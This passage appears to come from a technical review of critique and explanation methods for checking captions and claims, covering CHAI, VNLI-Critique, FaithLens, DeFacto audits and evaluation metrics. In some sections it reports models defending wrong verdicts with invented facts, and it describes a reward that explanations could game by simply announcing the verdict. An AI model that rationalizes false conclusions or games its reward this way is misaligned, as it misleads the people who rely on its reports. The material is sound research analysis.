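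Researchers can instead have a model write the explanations and ask people only to judge them, which is quicker and cheaper than having people write them. They can also pool several people's judgments and use low agreement to identify careless annotators. In *Reframing Human-AI Collaboration for Generating Free-Text Explanations*, Wiegreffe, Hessel and colleagues (2021) had GPT-3 generate several explanations for each item, and annotators marked each one acceptable or not. The researchers then trained a filter on a relatively small number of these judgments to pick out acceptable explanations automatically.

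DOCCI-Critique already has several candidate rationales for many sentences, so its annotators could vote on them without anyone writing more. But a vote on whether each rationale makes sense would probably approve all five flamingo rationales, since they are all true and support the verdict. To select "eleven", annotators would have to be asked which rationale best enables someone to correct the sentence.

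### An audit of human explanations

The human explanations behind FINAL come from DeFacto, a dataset that Liu, Deb and colleagues (2022) introduced in *On Improving Summarization Factual Consistency from Natural Language Feedback*. DeFacto's annotators read news articles alongside one-sentence summaries written by the PEGASUS model. They decided whether each summary agreed with its article, classified any errors as intrinsic or extrinsic, and explained their verdict. For inconsistent summaries, they also wrote instructions for fixing the summary and then a corrected version.

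Peisakhovsky and colleagues took 1,150 summaries that DeFacto labels inconsistent and 500 that it labels consistent. They rewrote the explanations as separate error descriptions themselves, because they considered the task too hard for crowdworkers. To estimate how much work this involved, they examined 400 inconsistent summaries containing 655 recorded errors:

| What the original explanation needed | Number of errors |
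|---|---|
| Nothing | 161 |
| Simple extraction from an explanation that lists several errors | 319 |
| Clarifying vague wording | 53 |
| Removing irrelevant information | 37 |
| Splitting a statement that merges several errors | 24 |
| Discarding the example, because the whole summary is unrelated to the article | 23 |
| Removing an alleged error that isn't one | 21 |
| Adding something the explanation left out | 17 |

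So 24.6% were usable unchanged, 48.7% needed simple extraction, and the remaining 26.7% needed harder work by experts.

A few cases show the harder part of the work. One explanation says that the summary contains information missing from the article, "e.g. BDO title, etc.", but doesn't specify that "etc." refers to a darts player's nationality. Another begins by confirming that two men were arrested and that the victim was attacked, then says that the article doesn't mention a stabbing. Most of this explanation, like most of the longest rationale about the checkered flag, describes what the summary gets right.

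One of the two objections in a third explanation is wrong. According to the article, 89 of 157 school closures were in rural areas, which the summary describes as "almost half" over the past decade. The annotator correctly objected to "almost half", since 89 is more than half of 157, but wrongly objected to "the past decade", which the article supports.

Outright mistakes like this were rare (21 of the 655 errors), but vague, tangled and padded explanations were more common. These flaws matter much more for a benchmark than for DeFacto's original purpose. DeFacto's annotators also wrote instructions and a corrected summary, and fixing even one error improves a summary. In a benchmark, if an error is missing, a model gets no penalty for overlooking it and loses points for finding it.

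Unrecorded errors were the largest problem. Peisakhovsky and colleagues prompted GPT-4o to list as many possible errors as it could, even doubtful ones, and people then screened its suggestions. This raised the number of recorded errors by 31%, from 1,627 to 2,131. Of the 500 summaries labeled consistent in DeFacto, 128 contained at least one error.

Two people separately screened 150 examples and agreed about 88% of the time (a kappa of 0.73). Peisakhovsky and colleagues also discarded 181 examples in which they couldn't decide whether a suggestion was a real error. In one, the summary calls an accident "serious", while the article says only that the injured person needed hospital treatment. The researchers acknowledge that errors may remain. Any that both the original annotators and GPT-4o overlooked are still missing.

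The audit is a reason not to treat human explanations as complete, but its figures don't transfer directly to DOCCI-Critique. Five people read each DOCCI-Critique sentence, so if one annotator misses an error, the other four may catch it. Some of that benefit is lost when only one rationale is kept, because an error mentioned only in the second-longest rationale never reaches the critic.

### Making the critique produce the correction

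A DeFacto annotator could correct an error in the revised summary and forget to mention it in the explanation. The guidelines for FINAL had to provide for exactly this case. Cen and colleagues designed a procedure, called CHAI (critique-based human-AI oversight), that makes such omissions visible by having a model carry out the corrections. CHAI produces detailed captions for short videos, with separate captions for the subjects, the scene, motion, spatial layout and camera work:

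1. People label features of the video that are easy to overlook, such as camera shake or a change of focus.
2. A vision-language model uses these labels to draft a caption.
3. An annotator watches the video and writes a critique of the draft, covering what is wrong or missing and how to fix it.
4. A model rewrites the caption according to the critique.
5. The annotator checks the result and revises the critique until the caption is right.

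In one example, the draft caption describes an aircraft flying from left to right with a large silver structure at its nose, producing a cloud behind it. The critique states that the aircraft flies from right to left, that the cloud was already there, and that the silver object is being towed behind the tail. The rewritten caption includes all three corrections. If the critique had stated only that the direction was wrong and the silver object misplaced, the model would have had to guess where the object belonged.

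The rewriting step tests the critique. An inaccurate critique introduces a mistake into the new caption, an incomplete one leaves an old mistake in place, and one without a fix gives the model too little information to correct the caption. In the flamingo example, the test would expose the problem with writing only that there seem to be more than eight. It might also reject "at least ten", depending on how precise the annotator wants the caption to be.

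Cen and colleagues required candidates to pass a series of exams on camera work and composition. More than 600 people applied, including video creators. About 20 were eventually promoted to captioning, and about eight of those became reviewers. New annotators usually needed one and a half to three months of paid training.

A reviewer checks every critique and rewritten caption and corrects any errors. Annotators earn a bonus for work without errors, and reviewers earn one for valid corrections. Annotators can appeal a correction.

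On average, a caption needed between 1.0 and 1.4 rounds of critique and revision, depending on the topic. Spatial captions needed the most, partly because models confuse a person's left with the left side of the frame. The process took about 15 minutes per video. Untrained crowdworkers took about as long to write captions from scratch, but their captions averaged 110 words, compared with 405 for CHAI's. Training annotators is the main obstacle to captioning more videos this way, and the main reason Cen and colleagues limited the first release to about 4,000 videos.

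Errors can still get through. In a published example about a diver, the draft ends with praise for the man's athletic form and the precision of his dive. CHAI's guidelines exclude such subjective impressions, but the praise isn't mentioned in the critique and remains in the final caption.

Other projects collect critiques without requiring anyone to use them. Cen and colleagues examined two such datasets, OpenAI's GDC, which covers summaries and answers about text, and MM-RLHF, which covers answers about videos. They counted a critique as constructive if an editor could use it to improve the answer without going back to the source. ChatGPT sorted the critiques, and people checked about 200 from each dataset. In GDC, 47% of the critiques of summaries and 49% of the critiques of answers were not constructive, compared with 90% of the critiques in MM-RLHF. Examples include "Describe him more"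 and "Green description error", which was about the colors of a Christmas tree.

### What damaged critiques do to a model

Each set of texts from CHAI contains the draft, the critique and the final caption. Cen and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-8B, an open vision-language model, on about 15,000 of these sets and kept about 5,000 for testing. The model learned to write captions, write critiques and judge whether a caption is accurate.

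To find out how much the quality of the critiques matters, Cen and colleagues trained other versions on critiques that language models had made worse. To make a critique inaccurate, the language models inserted a false point or replaced a correct detail with a wrong one. To make it incomplete, they removed one correction. To make it non-constructive, they kept the complaint and removed the fix, so that "the man is wearing black, not white" became "the man is not wearing white". Cen and colleagues also tried human critiques that reviewers had not yet checked, and critiques written by Gemini 2.5 Pro with and without access to the video.

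| Critiques used in training | Judging captions (% correct) | Writing captions (BLEU-4) | Writing critiques (BLEU-4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human, checked by reviewers | 89.8 | 18.2 | 41.7 |
| Human, before the check | 73.1 | 14.8 | 35.7 |
| Human, with the fix removed | 67.2 | 13.4 | 32.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, with the video | 62.0 | 12.7 | 26.2 |
| Human, made incomplete | 56.6 | 12.5 | 28.7 |
| Human, made inaccurate | 47.1 | 12.1 | 21.9 |
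| Gemini 2.5 Pro, without the video | 44.5 | 10.9 | 21.1 |

The column for judging captions measures what is known as reward modeling, because developers can use a model's judgments as a reward when they train other models. For each test video, the model sees the draft and the final caption separately and gives the probability that each one is accurate. It is correct if it gives the final caption the higher probability:

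$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[\,p(\text{yes} \mid v_i, \text{final}_i) > p(\text{yes} \mid v_i, \text{draft}_i)\,\big],$$

where $v_i$ is the video and $N$ the number of pairs. Guessing gives 50%.

Every kind of damage to the critiques lowered accuracy considerably. With inaccurate critiques, the model scored slightly below chance and no better than a version trained on captions alone (50.9%). Presumably the damaged critiques also made its judgments worse because one model learned all the tasks together.

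The versions in the table were damaged by different amounts and in overlapping ways, so the table should not be read as a ranking in which accuracy matters most, then completeness, then constructiveness. One version lost a single correction from each critique, while another lost every fix. When a critique made only one point, the instructions for making it incomplete were to replace it with a statement that the caption was accurate and needed no edits. The same replacement applied when removing the fixes would have left nothing. These statements were false because the captions were faulty, so the "incomplete" and "non-constructive" versions also contained inaccurate critiques.

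The gain from 73.1% to 89.8% after the reviewers' check is the most relevant result for anyone planning to collect critiques, because people produced both of the sets being compared. But reviewers corrected captions as well as critiques, so better captions may account for part of the gain.

Each pair in the test contains a first draft and a revision, so a model could learn to recognize signs of revision instead of checking the video. High accuracy on these pairs doesn't guarantee that the model would detect an error in an unfamiliar caption, or that its critiques would be right.

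The scores for writing are harder to interpret. BLEU-4 measures how many words and short phrases a text shares with a reference text. If $p_n$ is the share of the text's $n$-word sequences that also occur in the reference, then

$$\text{BLEU-4} = B\,(p_1\,p_2\,p_3\,p_4)^{1/4},$$

where $B$ is a penalty for texts shorter than the reference. The table gives the result multiplied by 100.

This formula can score a false critique higher than a true one. Suppose the reference is "Eleven flamingos are lined up, not eight." The critique "There are 11 flamingos in the image" is correct but scores 0 because it shares no two-word sequence with the reference. "Eight flamingos are lined up, not eleven" is false, but it has the same words in nearly the same order. The shares of its one-, two-, three- and four-word sequences that appear in the reference are 1, 4/6, 3/5 and 2/4, which gives a score of 67.

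BLEU-4 is easier to justify for long captions. Cen and colleagues found that it ranked pairs of captions in the same order as human ratings 95.4% of the time. That figure is somewhat inflated, because some of the captions were deliberately false in every detail and automatically received the lowest rating. For critiques, a model trained on examples without fixes will produce text that shares fewer words with references that contain them. Part of the drop from 41.7 to 32.9 therefore occurs because BLEU-4 measures word overlap.

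Cen and colleagues recognize that critiques vary too much in style to be compared directly with any reliability, so they also had ChatGPT revise the draft according to the critique and compared the revised caption with the reference. On this measure, the model trained on checked critiques scored 15.9, about twice Gemini 3.1 Pro's 7.5. On BLEU-4, the trained model had scored 41.7, almost thirteen times Gemini's 3.3. The scales aren't strictly comparable, but much of the BLEU-4 gap probably comes from the trained model having learned how CHAI's annotators phrase their critiques.

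## Judging first and explaining afterwards

VNLI-Critique first gives a yes-or-no verdict on a sentence, then explains each "no" in response to a second prompt. This order keeps the compute needed for checking low, but the model also has to explain any "no" that is mistaken.

### One model, two prompts

VNLI-Critique is a 10-billion-parameter version of PaliGemma 2, which combines the visual encoder SigLIP with the language model Gemma 2. The encoder turns a 448 × 448 pixel image into 1,024 vectors.

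Gordon and colleagues trained it on the annotated captions from more than 70 PaliGemma 2 variants. The same parameters learned from two kinds of example:

1. **Verdict:** Given the image, the sentence and the text before it, the prompt asks "does the following text align with the image". The target answer is "Yes" or "No".
2. **Critique:** The model receives the same material, but the prompt states that the sentence "is considered inaccurate" and asks for an explanation of the inaccuracies. The target answer is the longest rationale.

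Training updated all the model's parameters over five passes through the data, with batches of 128 examples and a constant learning rate of $10^{-6}$. It took an hour and a half on 128 of Google's TPU v5e chips and cost about $230, not counting the annotators' pay.

### How accurate the verdicts are

Gordon and colleagues tested the verdicts on DOCCI-Critique and on two datasets from other teams. M-HalDetect contains machine-written descriptions of photographs, and CHOCOLATE contains descriptions of charts. The table gives macro-F1 scores.

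| Model | DOCCI-Critique | M-HalDetect | CHOCOLATE |
|---|---|---|---|
| VNLI-Critique | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.68 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| GPT-4o | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.36 | 0.75 | 0.74 |

VNLI-Critique had a clear lead only on DOCCI-Critique, where its training gave it an advantage. Its training captions described photographs from the same collection, and the annotators followed the same protocol, so it could learn what they counted as an error. On M-HalDetect it beat Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a smaller model with no special training for the task, by just 0.01. On CHOCOLATE it came last of the four models in the table, which isn't surprising since it had no training on charts.

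People judged 97% of the sentences in GPT-4o's captions correct, but Qwen rejected more than 80% of them. Its score of 0.36 on DOCCI-Critique therefore shouldn't be taken as a measure of its visual ability. A different prompt or threshold might have raised the score considerably.

Newer general models have roughly caught up with VNLI-Critique on M-HalDetect. *HalDec-Bench* (Saito, Shinoda and colleagues, 2026) reports a ROC-AUC of 0.854 for GPT-5 mini, compared with 0.86 for VNLI-Critique. GPT-5 mini had no special training and was given each sentence without the preceding text. However, differences in how the two teams prepared the data could matter more than the gap between the scores. *HalluScope* (2026) also covers part of M-HalDetect, but it uses different metrics, so its scores aren't comparable.

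Saito and colleagues also built a benchmark of about 104,000 sentences. Their default prompt asks for a score from 0 to 100 and then a reason, so the verdict again comes first, but both are in a single reply. They didn't test VNLI-Critique. Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, had the highest average ROC-AUC on captions from eight models, at 0.80, followed by GPT-5 at 0.78 and GPT-5 mini at 0.73. GPT-4o scored 0.66.

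Better captioning models make errors that are harder to catch. GPT-5's ROC-AUC was 0.85 on captions from ShareGPT, an older model, but 0.72 on captions from GPT-4o. Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.54 on its own captions, barely better than guessing. Most of the captions in DOCCI-Critique come from models much weaker than GPT-4o, so VNLI-Critique's score of 0.83 probably overstates how well it would do on captions from current models.

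Saito and colleagues also tested whether it helps to include the preceding sentences, as VNLI-Critique's prompts do. For GPT-5 mini, this raised the ROC-AUC by 0.011 on one captioning model's output and lowered it by 0.007 and 0.016 on the output of two others. Many caption sentences make sense on their own, and the extra text may worsen the judgments of a model that hasn't learned to use it.

### Ranking captioning models

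Gordon and colleagues also used the verdicts to rank the 14 captioning models in DOCCI-Critique by three measures of captioning accuracy. The table gives the Spearman correlations between these rankings and those based on human labels.

| Checker | Captions with no errors | Correct sentences overall | Correct sentences, averaged per caption |
|---|---|---|---|
| VNLI-Critique | 0.981 | 0.979 | 0.968 |
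| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.972 | 0.976 | 0.956 |
| GPT-4o | 0.920 | 0.975 | 0.987 |

With 14 models, the denominator in Spearman's formula is 14 × (14² − 1) = 2,730. Swapping two neighbors in a perfect ranking adds 2 to the sum of squared differences, which lowers the correlation by 12/2,730, or about 0.004. VNLI-Critique's lead over Gemini 2.0 Flash therefore equals about two such swaps in the first column and less than one in the second.

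Even the order of the checkers in the second column is doubtful. In the published rankings, VNLI-Critique puts the captioning model Molmo ninth instead of sixth and misplaces five others by one position each. The squared differences add up to 14, which gives a correlation of 0.969, not 0.979. The same calculation for GPT-4o gives 0.978, which would put it ahead of VNLI-Critique.

A correlation of 0.98 over 14 models is still good evidence that a checker can tell strong captioning models from weak ones. A standard approximation gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.93 to 0.99. But the share of correct sentences ranged from 48% for MiniGPT-4 to 97% for GPT-4o, which makes the models easier to rank. The result is only weak evidence that VNLI-Critique could rank several models that are all about 97% accurate.

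A checker can rank models well even if its scores are wrong in absolute terms. People found no errors in 64% of Gemini 1.5 Pro's captions, while VNLI-Critique passed only 43% of the captions and Gemini 2.0 Flash passed 84%. VNLI-Critique is too strict and Gemini 2.0 Flash is too lenient, but both are consistent enough to produce a good ranking. A checker also doesn't need especially accurate verdicts on single sentences to rank models well. GPT-4o's macro-F1 on DOCCI-Critique is 0.09 lower than VNLI-Critique's, yet the two rank models about equally well.

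### Did learning to write critiques help?

All these scores come from the yes-or-no answers. VNLI-Critique writes its critiques in a separate step after giving its answer, so it would have scored the same if every critique had been nonsense. The scores are therefore no evidence that critiques are useful.

Learning to write critiques might still have improved the verdicts, since both tasks use the same parameters. A model trained to explain that a car's number is on the front, not the side, may learn to use position more in its judgments. This effect is plausible because Cen and colleagues' video model became worse at judging captions when its training critiques were damaged.

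Testing this would require a second version of VNLI-Critique, trained only on the yes-or-no examples. Gordon and colleagues don't report one, although a training run would have cost only about $230. The closest comparison in their results is with an untuned PaliGemma 2, which had a macro-F1 of 0.23 on DOCCI-Critique. Training raised this to 0.83, but the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from the critiques.

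*From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares critiques with label-only verdicts by varying the prompt rather than the training. Two language models judged whether answers to medical and scientific questions met a list of criteria. Depending on the prompt, they gave a verdict alone, a verdict followed by a critique, or a critique followed by a verdict. Putting the verdict before the critique gave the most accurate verdicts in five of eight settings, measured against the majority vote of three stronger models.

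Zhang and colleagues then used the verdicts as rewards for training small models. Judges that gave a verdict and then a critique produced the best average result in 12 of 16 comparisons, but many of the differences were no larger than the variation between runs. Because these judges wrote the critique after the verdict, its content could not affect the verdict, so any real advantage over the verdict alone must come from asking for a critique.

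### What the order saves

A model that judges first writes critiques only for the sentences it rejects. GPT-4o's 100 captions in DOCCI-Critique contain about 620 sentences, and VNLI-Critique rejects about 5% of them. Checking them all therefore takes about 620 one-word answers and about 31 critiques.

The first step also produces a probability, which developers can use to decide which sentences need a critique. If the checker flags too many correct sentences, they can adjust the threshold without running it again. They can also use one model for verdicts and another for critiques.

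Even a mediocre score can be useful for filtering. Saito and colleagues had Llama 4 score sentences from GPT-4o's captions, and its ROC-AUC was only 0.68. About 8% of the sentences contained errors, but only 5% of the highest-scoring fifth did.

Reading a probability from the first word works only if the model reliably begins with its verdict. In *The First Token Is Not the Verdict*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) studied language models that choose the better of two answers. Three Qwen3 models didn't begin with a verdict on 12% to 49% of pairs. When the researchers read a choice from the first word anyway, swapping the order of the answers changed the choice 89.7% of the time, compared with 47.5% when the models wrote out their full response. VNLI-Critique should rarely have this problem because it learned to answer "Yes" or "No", but developers who use a general model should check for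 it.

### Explaining an error that isn't there

The critique prompt doesn't allow for the possibility that the verdict was wrong. It states that the sentence is inaccurate, and in training it always came with a sentence that annotators had rejected. VNLI-Critique therefore had no examples of replying to this prompt that a sentence is correct.

If VNLI-Critique wrongly flags a sentence that correctly counts eleven flamingos, it might write, "There are ten flamingos, not eleven." This has the same form as a good critique, so an editor couldn't tell from the wording that it is wrong. The prompt also leaves out the model's confidence, so a sentence with a 49% probability of being correct gets the same treatment as one with a 1% probability.

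False flags are fairly common. When Gordon and colleagues tested VNLI-Critique as part of a system for correcting captions, people judged that 15% of the sentences it flagged in the DetailCaps-4870 collection were correct, as were 24% of those it flagged in PixelProse. Gordon and colleagues call the 15% a false positive rate, which usually means the share of correct sentences that a checker flags. Their figure is the share of flags that are false, so precision on DetailCaps-4870 was 85%.

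Precision limits the share of critiques that can be right. VNLI-Critique's precision on DetailCaps-4870 is 0.85. If it correctly explained 80% of the real errors it flagged, and described a nonexistent error after every false flag, then 0.85 × 0.80 = 68% of its critiques would be right.

As captions improve, a larger share of a checker's flags are false. A checker might catch 80% of wrong sentences and falsely flag 10% of correct ones. If 40 of 100 sentences are wrong, it flags 32 of those and 6 correct ones, so about 16% of its flags are false. If only 5 are wrong, it flags 4 of those and 9 or 10 correct ones, so about 70% of its flags are false.

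The effect already appears in GPT-4o's captions. People judged about 3% of the sentences wrong, while VNLI-Critique rejected about 5%. Even if it caught every real error, about two-fifths of its roughly 31 critiques would be about correct sentences. Because both percentages are rounded, this minimum could be anywhere from about one-fifth to slightly more than half.

Gordon and colleagues had people rate VNLI-Critique's critiques only for sentences already known to be wrong, so it is unknown how often the model invents an error after flagging a correct sentence. In the closest experiment, which is on text, Devasier (2026), in *Reasoning or Rationalization?*, used LLaDA-8B, a language model that can fill in missing words in any order, to check 500 claims against evidence. Devasier held the wrong verdict in place and had the model fill in the justification around it.

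In 44% of cases, the justification contradicted the verdict and supported the right answer. In the other 56%, the model defended the wrong verdict, usually with faulty logic (37% of all cases) and sometimes with invented facts (13%). For example, one claim correctly stated that Amy Coney Barrett joined the US Supreme Court on October 26, 2020. The evidence confirmed her appointment but gave no date. LLaDA had to justify the verdict "false", and wrote that the date was wrong and that the real one was September 26.

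Devasier then removed words such as "false" from these justifications and had LLaDA judge the claims again with the justifications in view. LLaDA got only 17.2% of the true claims right, which suggests that asking a model to reconsider after showing it its own critique isn't a reliable way to catch false flags. VNLI-Critique is a different kind of model and works with images, so the 56% may not apply to it. However, its training gave it less incentive than LLaDA's did to contradict a verdict.

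Models also tend to accept false assumptions in ordinary questions. In *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026) turned about 13,000 claims into questions and requests that assumed, with varying strength, that the claims were true. Models that reason before answering failed to challenge 26% to 42% of the false claims. When told to write a text supporting the claim with evidence, they failed to challenge 37% to 70%. With VNLI-Critique's second prompt, the model similarly receives the conclusion and only has to support it.

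One remedy is to let the critic answer that nothing is wrong. *GAVEL* (Gao, Hashimoto and Saito, 2026) did this with human annotators. GPT-5 mini picked out captions that seemed not to match their images, and the annotators either explained the error or reported that there wasn't one. They found no error in 7.3% of the training pairs. A critic model could learn to do the same from correct sentences paired with the target answer "no error".

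Such a critic would need testing on both correct and incorrect sentences. Gao and colleagues scored models' explanations from 0 to 100 and gave credit on correct captions for finding no errors. GPT-5 averaged 70 overall but only 58 on correct captions, its worst category. InternVL3.5-8B, a much smaller model, scored 82 on correct captions but only 44 overall, probably because it often fails to detect errors.

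## Explaining first and judging afterwards

FaithLens, the text checker that Si and colleagues built, reverses VNLI-Critique's order. Given a document and a claim, it writes step-by-step reasoning, then a short explanation for the user, then "Yes" or "No". With $r$ for the reasoning, $e$ for the explanation and $y$ for the verdict, the probability of a complete answer is

$$P(r, e, y \mid doc, c) = P(r \mid doc, c)\;P(e \mid doc, c, r)\;P(y \mid doc, c, r, e).$$

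FaithLens writes its explanation before its verdict, and the verdict depends on that explanation, so a good explanation can improve the verdict and a bad one can make it worse. This approach also requires FaithLens to write reasoning and an explanation for every claim, including the correct ones.

### How FaithLens learns to explain

The public training data Lei and colleagues assembled for their checker has labels but no explanations. Si and colleagues took 35,554 of its document-claim pairs and had DeepSeek-V3.2-Think, a large reasoning model, write reasoning $\hat r$, an explanation $\hat e$ and a label $\hat y$ for each. They then applied three filters, where $y^*$ is the original label.

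1. **Label agreement.** An example stays only if $\hat y = y^*$.
2. **A useful explanation.** Perplexity (PPL) is high when a model gives a text low probability, and for a one-word label it is simply 1 divided by that probability. An example stays only if adding the explanation lowers the perplexity of the true label:

$$\text{PPL}(y^* \mid doc, c, \hat r, \hat e) < \text{PPL}(y^* \mid doc, c, \hat r).$$

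3. **Help with varied examples.** A program sorts the pairs into $K = 10$ clusters by meaning and takes the most central example of each as a probe. The candidate $\hat s$ goes into the prompt as a worked example, and it stays only if it lowers the perplexity of the true label for at least half the probes:

$$\big|\{\,i : \text{PPL}(y_i^* \mid \hat s, x_i) < \text{PPL}(y_i^* \mid x_i)\,\}\big| \ge K/2,$$

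where $x_i$ is the document, claim, reasoning and explanation of probe $i$.

Si and colleagues computed the perplexities with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the model they were about to train. If the model assigns the true label a probability of 0.80 given the reasoning alone and 0.90 given both the reasoning and the explanation, the perplexity falls from 1.25 to 1.11 and the example passes the second filter.

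| Filter | Examples removed | Examples left |
|---|---|---|
| Label agreement | 14,258 | 21,296 |
| A useful explanation | 4,363 | 16,933 |
| Help with varied examples | 5,004 | 11,929 |

The first filter removed 40% of the data. Si and colleagues treat every disagreement with the labels as DeepSeek's mistake, and some of the data was written to be difficult. But DeepSeek did well on their test benchmarks, so some of the discarded labels were probably wrong or debatable. If so, the filter improved the labels as well as the explanations.

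After learning to imitate the remaining 11,929 examples, the model went through reinforcement learning on another 16,714 pairs. It wrote seven answers to each pair, and training made the answers with above-average rewards more likely. The reward is a sum of three parts, each worth 0 or 1:

$$R = R_{\text{pred}} + R_{\text{exp}} + R_{\text{format}}.$$

The first part rewards a correct verdict and the last rewards correct formatting. For $R_{\text{exp}}$, an untuned copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the "novice", receives the document, the claim and the explanation, but not the reasoning. The explanation earns the point if the novice then gives the right label:

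$$R_{\text{exp}} = \mathbf{1}\big[\,\mathcal{M}_{\text{nov}}(doc, c, e) = y^*\,\big].$$

The idea is that an explanation must be clear and informative if it enables a weak model to judge the claim correctly.

### Explanations that announce the verdict

In one of Si and colleagues' examples, the claim dates the film *Tom and Jerry: A Nutcracker Tale* to 1940, but the document calls it a 2007 film. A useful explanation would point out the date. But only the novice's yes-or-no answer counts, so "The document does not support this claim" would probably earn the same point by leading the novice to answer "No". The false statement that the document dates the film to 2003 would probably earn it too.

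Weak models can be easily swayed by reasoning. In *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026), several models graded DeepSeek-V3.1's answers to factual questions, of which 35.6% were correct. Qwen3-8B judged 63.8% of the answers correct when given the answers alone, and 93.6% when also given the reasoning behind them. GPT-4o's rate rose only from 51.8% to 56.8%. If explanations sway FaithLens's novice as easily as that reasoning swayed Qwen3-8B, $R_{\text{exp}}$ mostly rewards arguing for the right verdict, which overlaps heavily with $R_{\text{pred}}$.

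The novice model can also answer correctly without help from the explanation, so bad explanations must sometimes earn the reward. When Si and colleagues replaced the novice with a stronger model, DeepSeek-V3.2-Think, the average rating of FaithLens's explanations fell from 90.4 to 86.5. They suggest that bad explanations earn the reward because a strong model can ignore them and still answer correctly.

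The general problem is called label leakage. In *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) studied whether explanations help an observer, usually a second model, predict a model's output. An explanation leaks the label if the observer can predict the output from the explanation alone.

Their leakage-adjusted simulatability score (LAS) measures how much explanations help once leakage is taken into account. Let $a_i$ be 1 if the observer predicts output $i$ correctly from the input and the explanation, and $b_i$ be 1 if it does so from the input alone. The score averages the difference within the leaking and non-leaking groups, then gives both groups equal weight:

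$$\text{LAS}_k = \frac{1}{n_k}\sum_{i \in \text{group } k}(a_i - b_i), \qquad \text{LAS} = \tfrac{1}{2}(\text{LAS}_0 + \text{LAS}_1),$$

where group 1 leaks, group 0 does not, and $n_k$ is the size of each group.

Suppose that 90 of 100 explanations leak the answer. On those 90, the observer is right 60 times without the explanation and 87 times with it, a gain of 0.30. On the other 10, it is right 6 times without the explanation and 5 times with it, a loss of 0.10. The raw gain over all 100 is 26 percentage points, but the LAS is only 0.10 because the explanations that don't leak the answer slightly lower the observer's accuracy.

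Adjusting for explanations that give away the model's output can reverse a conclusion about how useful the explanations are. On a natural language inference task, one of Hase and colleagues' models wrote explanations that let the observer predict 93.7% of its outputs. But its leakage-adjusted simulatability (LAS) score was −15.8 percentage points, because the explanations that didn't give away the output misled the observer.

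Leakage isn't a fault in itself. Hase and colleagues estimate that human explanations leaked about 97% of the time on that task and about 85% on a set of commonsense questions. A critique saying that the film is from 2007, not 1940, gives away the verdict, as it should. An explanation should be judged on whether it adds anything to the verdict.

The appendix to the FaithLens paper doesn't settle this. Si and colleagues report no test in which the novice sees the explanation without the document or without the sentences that state the verdict. Both of the FaithLens explanations they print end by stating the verdict, but they also identify the error. One gives the film's real year, and the other points out that the document lists several federal laws but never mentions the Lanham Act, which the claim cites. So FaithLens did not end up merely announcing verdicts, although its reward allowed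 that. One likely reason is that it had already learned to imitate DeepSeek's fuller explanations.

There are several ways to close the loophole. Hase and colleagues trained models with a reward that subtracts what the explanation reveals by itself:

$$\alpha\,p(\hat y \mid x, e) - (1 - \alpha)\,p(\hat y \mid e),$$

where $x$ is the input, $\hat y$ is the model's output and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the terms. In one case this lowered the leakage rate from 85.6% to 75.2%. But with the more stable of their two training methods, LAS improved significantly in only one of four cases.

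Another option is to change the question, as in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), where a second model reads an explanation and predicts how the first model will answer an altered version of the question. For the film, the altered claim might give the year as 2007. The explanation "the film is from 2007" would then lead the second model to the right answer, but "The document does not support this claim" would mislead it. Explanations raised the accuracy of strong predictors by about 5 percentage points and that of weaker ones by 11 to 12.

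A third option is to compare critiques with human ones, as *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) and *EnGRICH* (2026) do. In *EnGRICH*, a language model splits the critique into points and matches them to points from human feedback, which gives an F1 score, as in FINAL. A critique that only announces a verdict matches no specific point and scores about 0. This approach needs human feedback for every example, which Si and colleagues' method was designed to avoid.

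### What the explanations contribute to FaithLens's verdicts

Si and colleagues tested FaithLens on 12 benchmarks of claims about documents. Its average macro-F1 was 86.4. GPT-5.2, a much larger general model from December 2025, scored 86.1, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 56.3 before training.

FaithLens's lead over GPT-5.2 is too small to mean much. GPT-5.2 did better on seven benchmarks, FaithLens on four, and they tied on one. Prompts also make a large difference. Giving OpenAI's older model o1 a few worked examples raised its score from 76.8 to 85.1, but Si and colleagues don't report the same test for GPT-5.2. FaithLens has a much clearer advantage in cost, at $0.10 for checking about 1,200 claims compared with $15.30 for GPT-5.2.

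To find out whether the explanations made the verdicts better, it is more useful to compare versions of FaithLens.

| Version | Macro-F1 | Explanation rating | What differs from the full version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full FaithLens | 86.4 | 90.4 | |
| No explanation reward | 85.7 | 84.7 | The reward |
| No explanation filter | 85.8 | 83.4 | The training examples |
| No filters at all | 81.2 | 82.3 | The training examples |
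| Imitation of reasoning and explanations | 82.6 | 83.8 | No reinforcement learning |
| Imitation of reasoning only | 81.2 | 75.0 | No reinforcement learning or explanations |
| Imitation of explanations only | 75.8 | 81.9 | No reinforcement learning or reasoning |
| Labels only | 79.1 | None | No reasoning, explanations, filters or reinforcement learning |

The 7.3-point difference between the full version and the one trained only on labels is the largest that seems to favor explanations, but it doesn't isolate their effect. The label-only version learned from all 52,268 unfiltered examples and had no reasoning or reinforcement learning. Si and colleagues don't report a proper control, which would learn from the filtered examples and receive the reward for correct verdicts but write no explanations.

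Removing the explanation reward is a cleaner test, and it lowered the score by only 0.7 points. The reward raised scores on seven benchmarks, by as much as 5.1 points on summaries of meetings, but lowered them on four, by as much as 4.1 points on summaries of news. Si and colleagues tested the trained model twice, which doesn't show how much the score would vary between training runs, so the 0.7-point difference could easily be noise.

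Among the versions trained only by imitation, adding explanations to reasoning raised macro-F1 by 1.4 points, while adding reasoning to explanations raised it by 6.8, so reasoning evidently helped more than explanations did. The version that wrote an explanation with no reasoning before it did worse than the label-only version, though the latter had more than four times as many training examples.

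In perhaps the most informative test, which involved no training, Si and colleagues gave 11 general models two prompts. The first asked for reasoning and then a verdict, and the second also asked for an explanation between the two. The second prompt raised the macro-F1 of seven models and lowered that of four, with an average change of 0.04 points. Once a model has reasoned about a claim, writing an explanation as well seems to improve its verdict very little.

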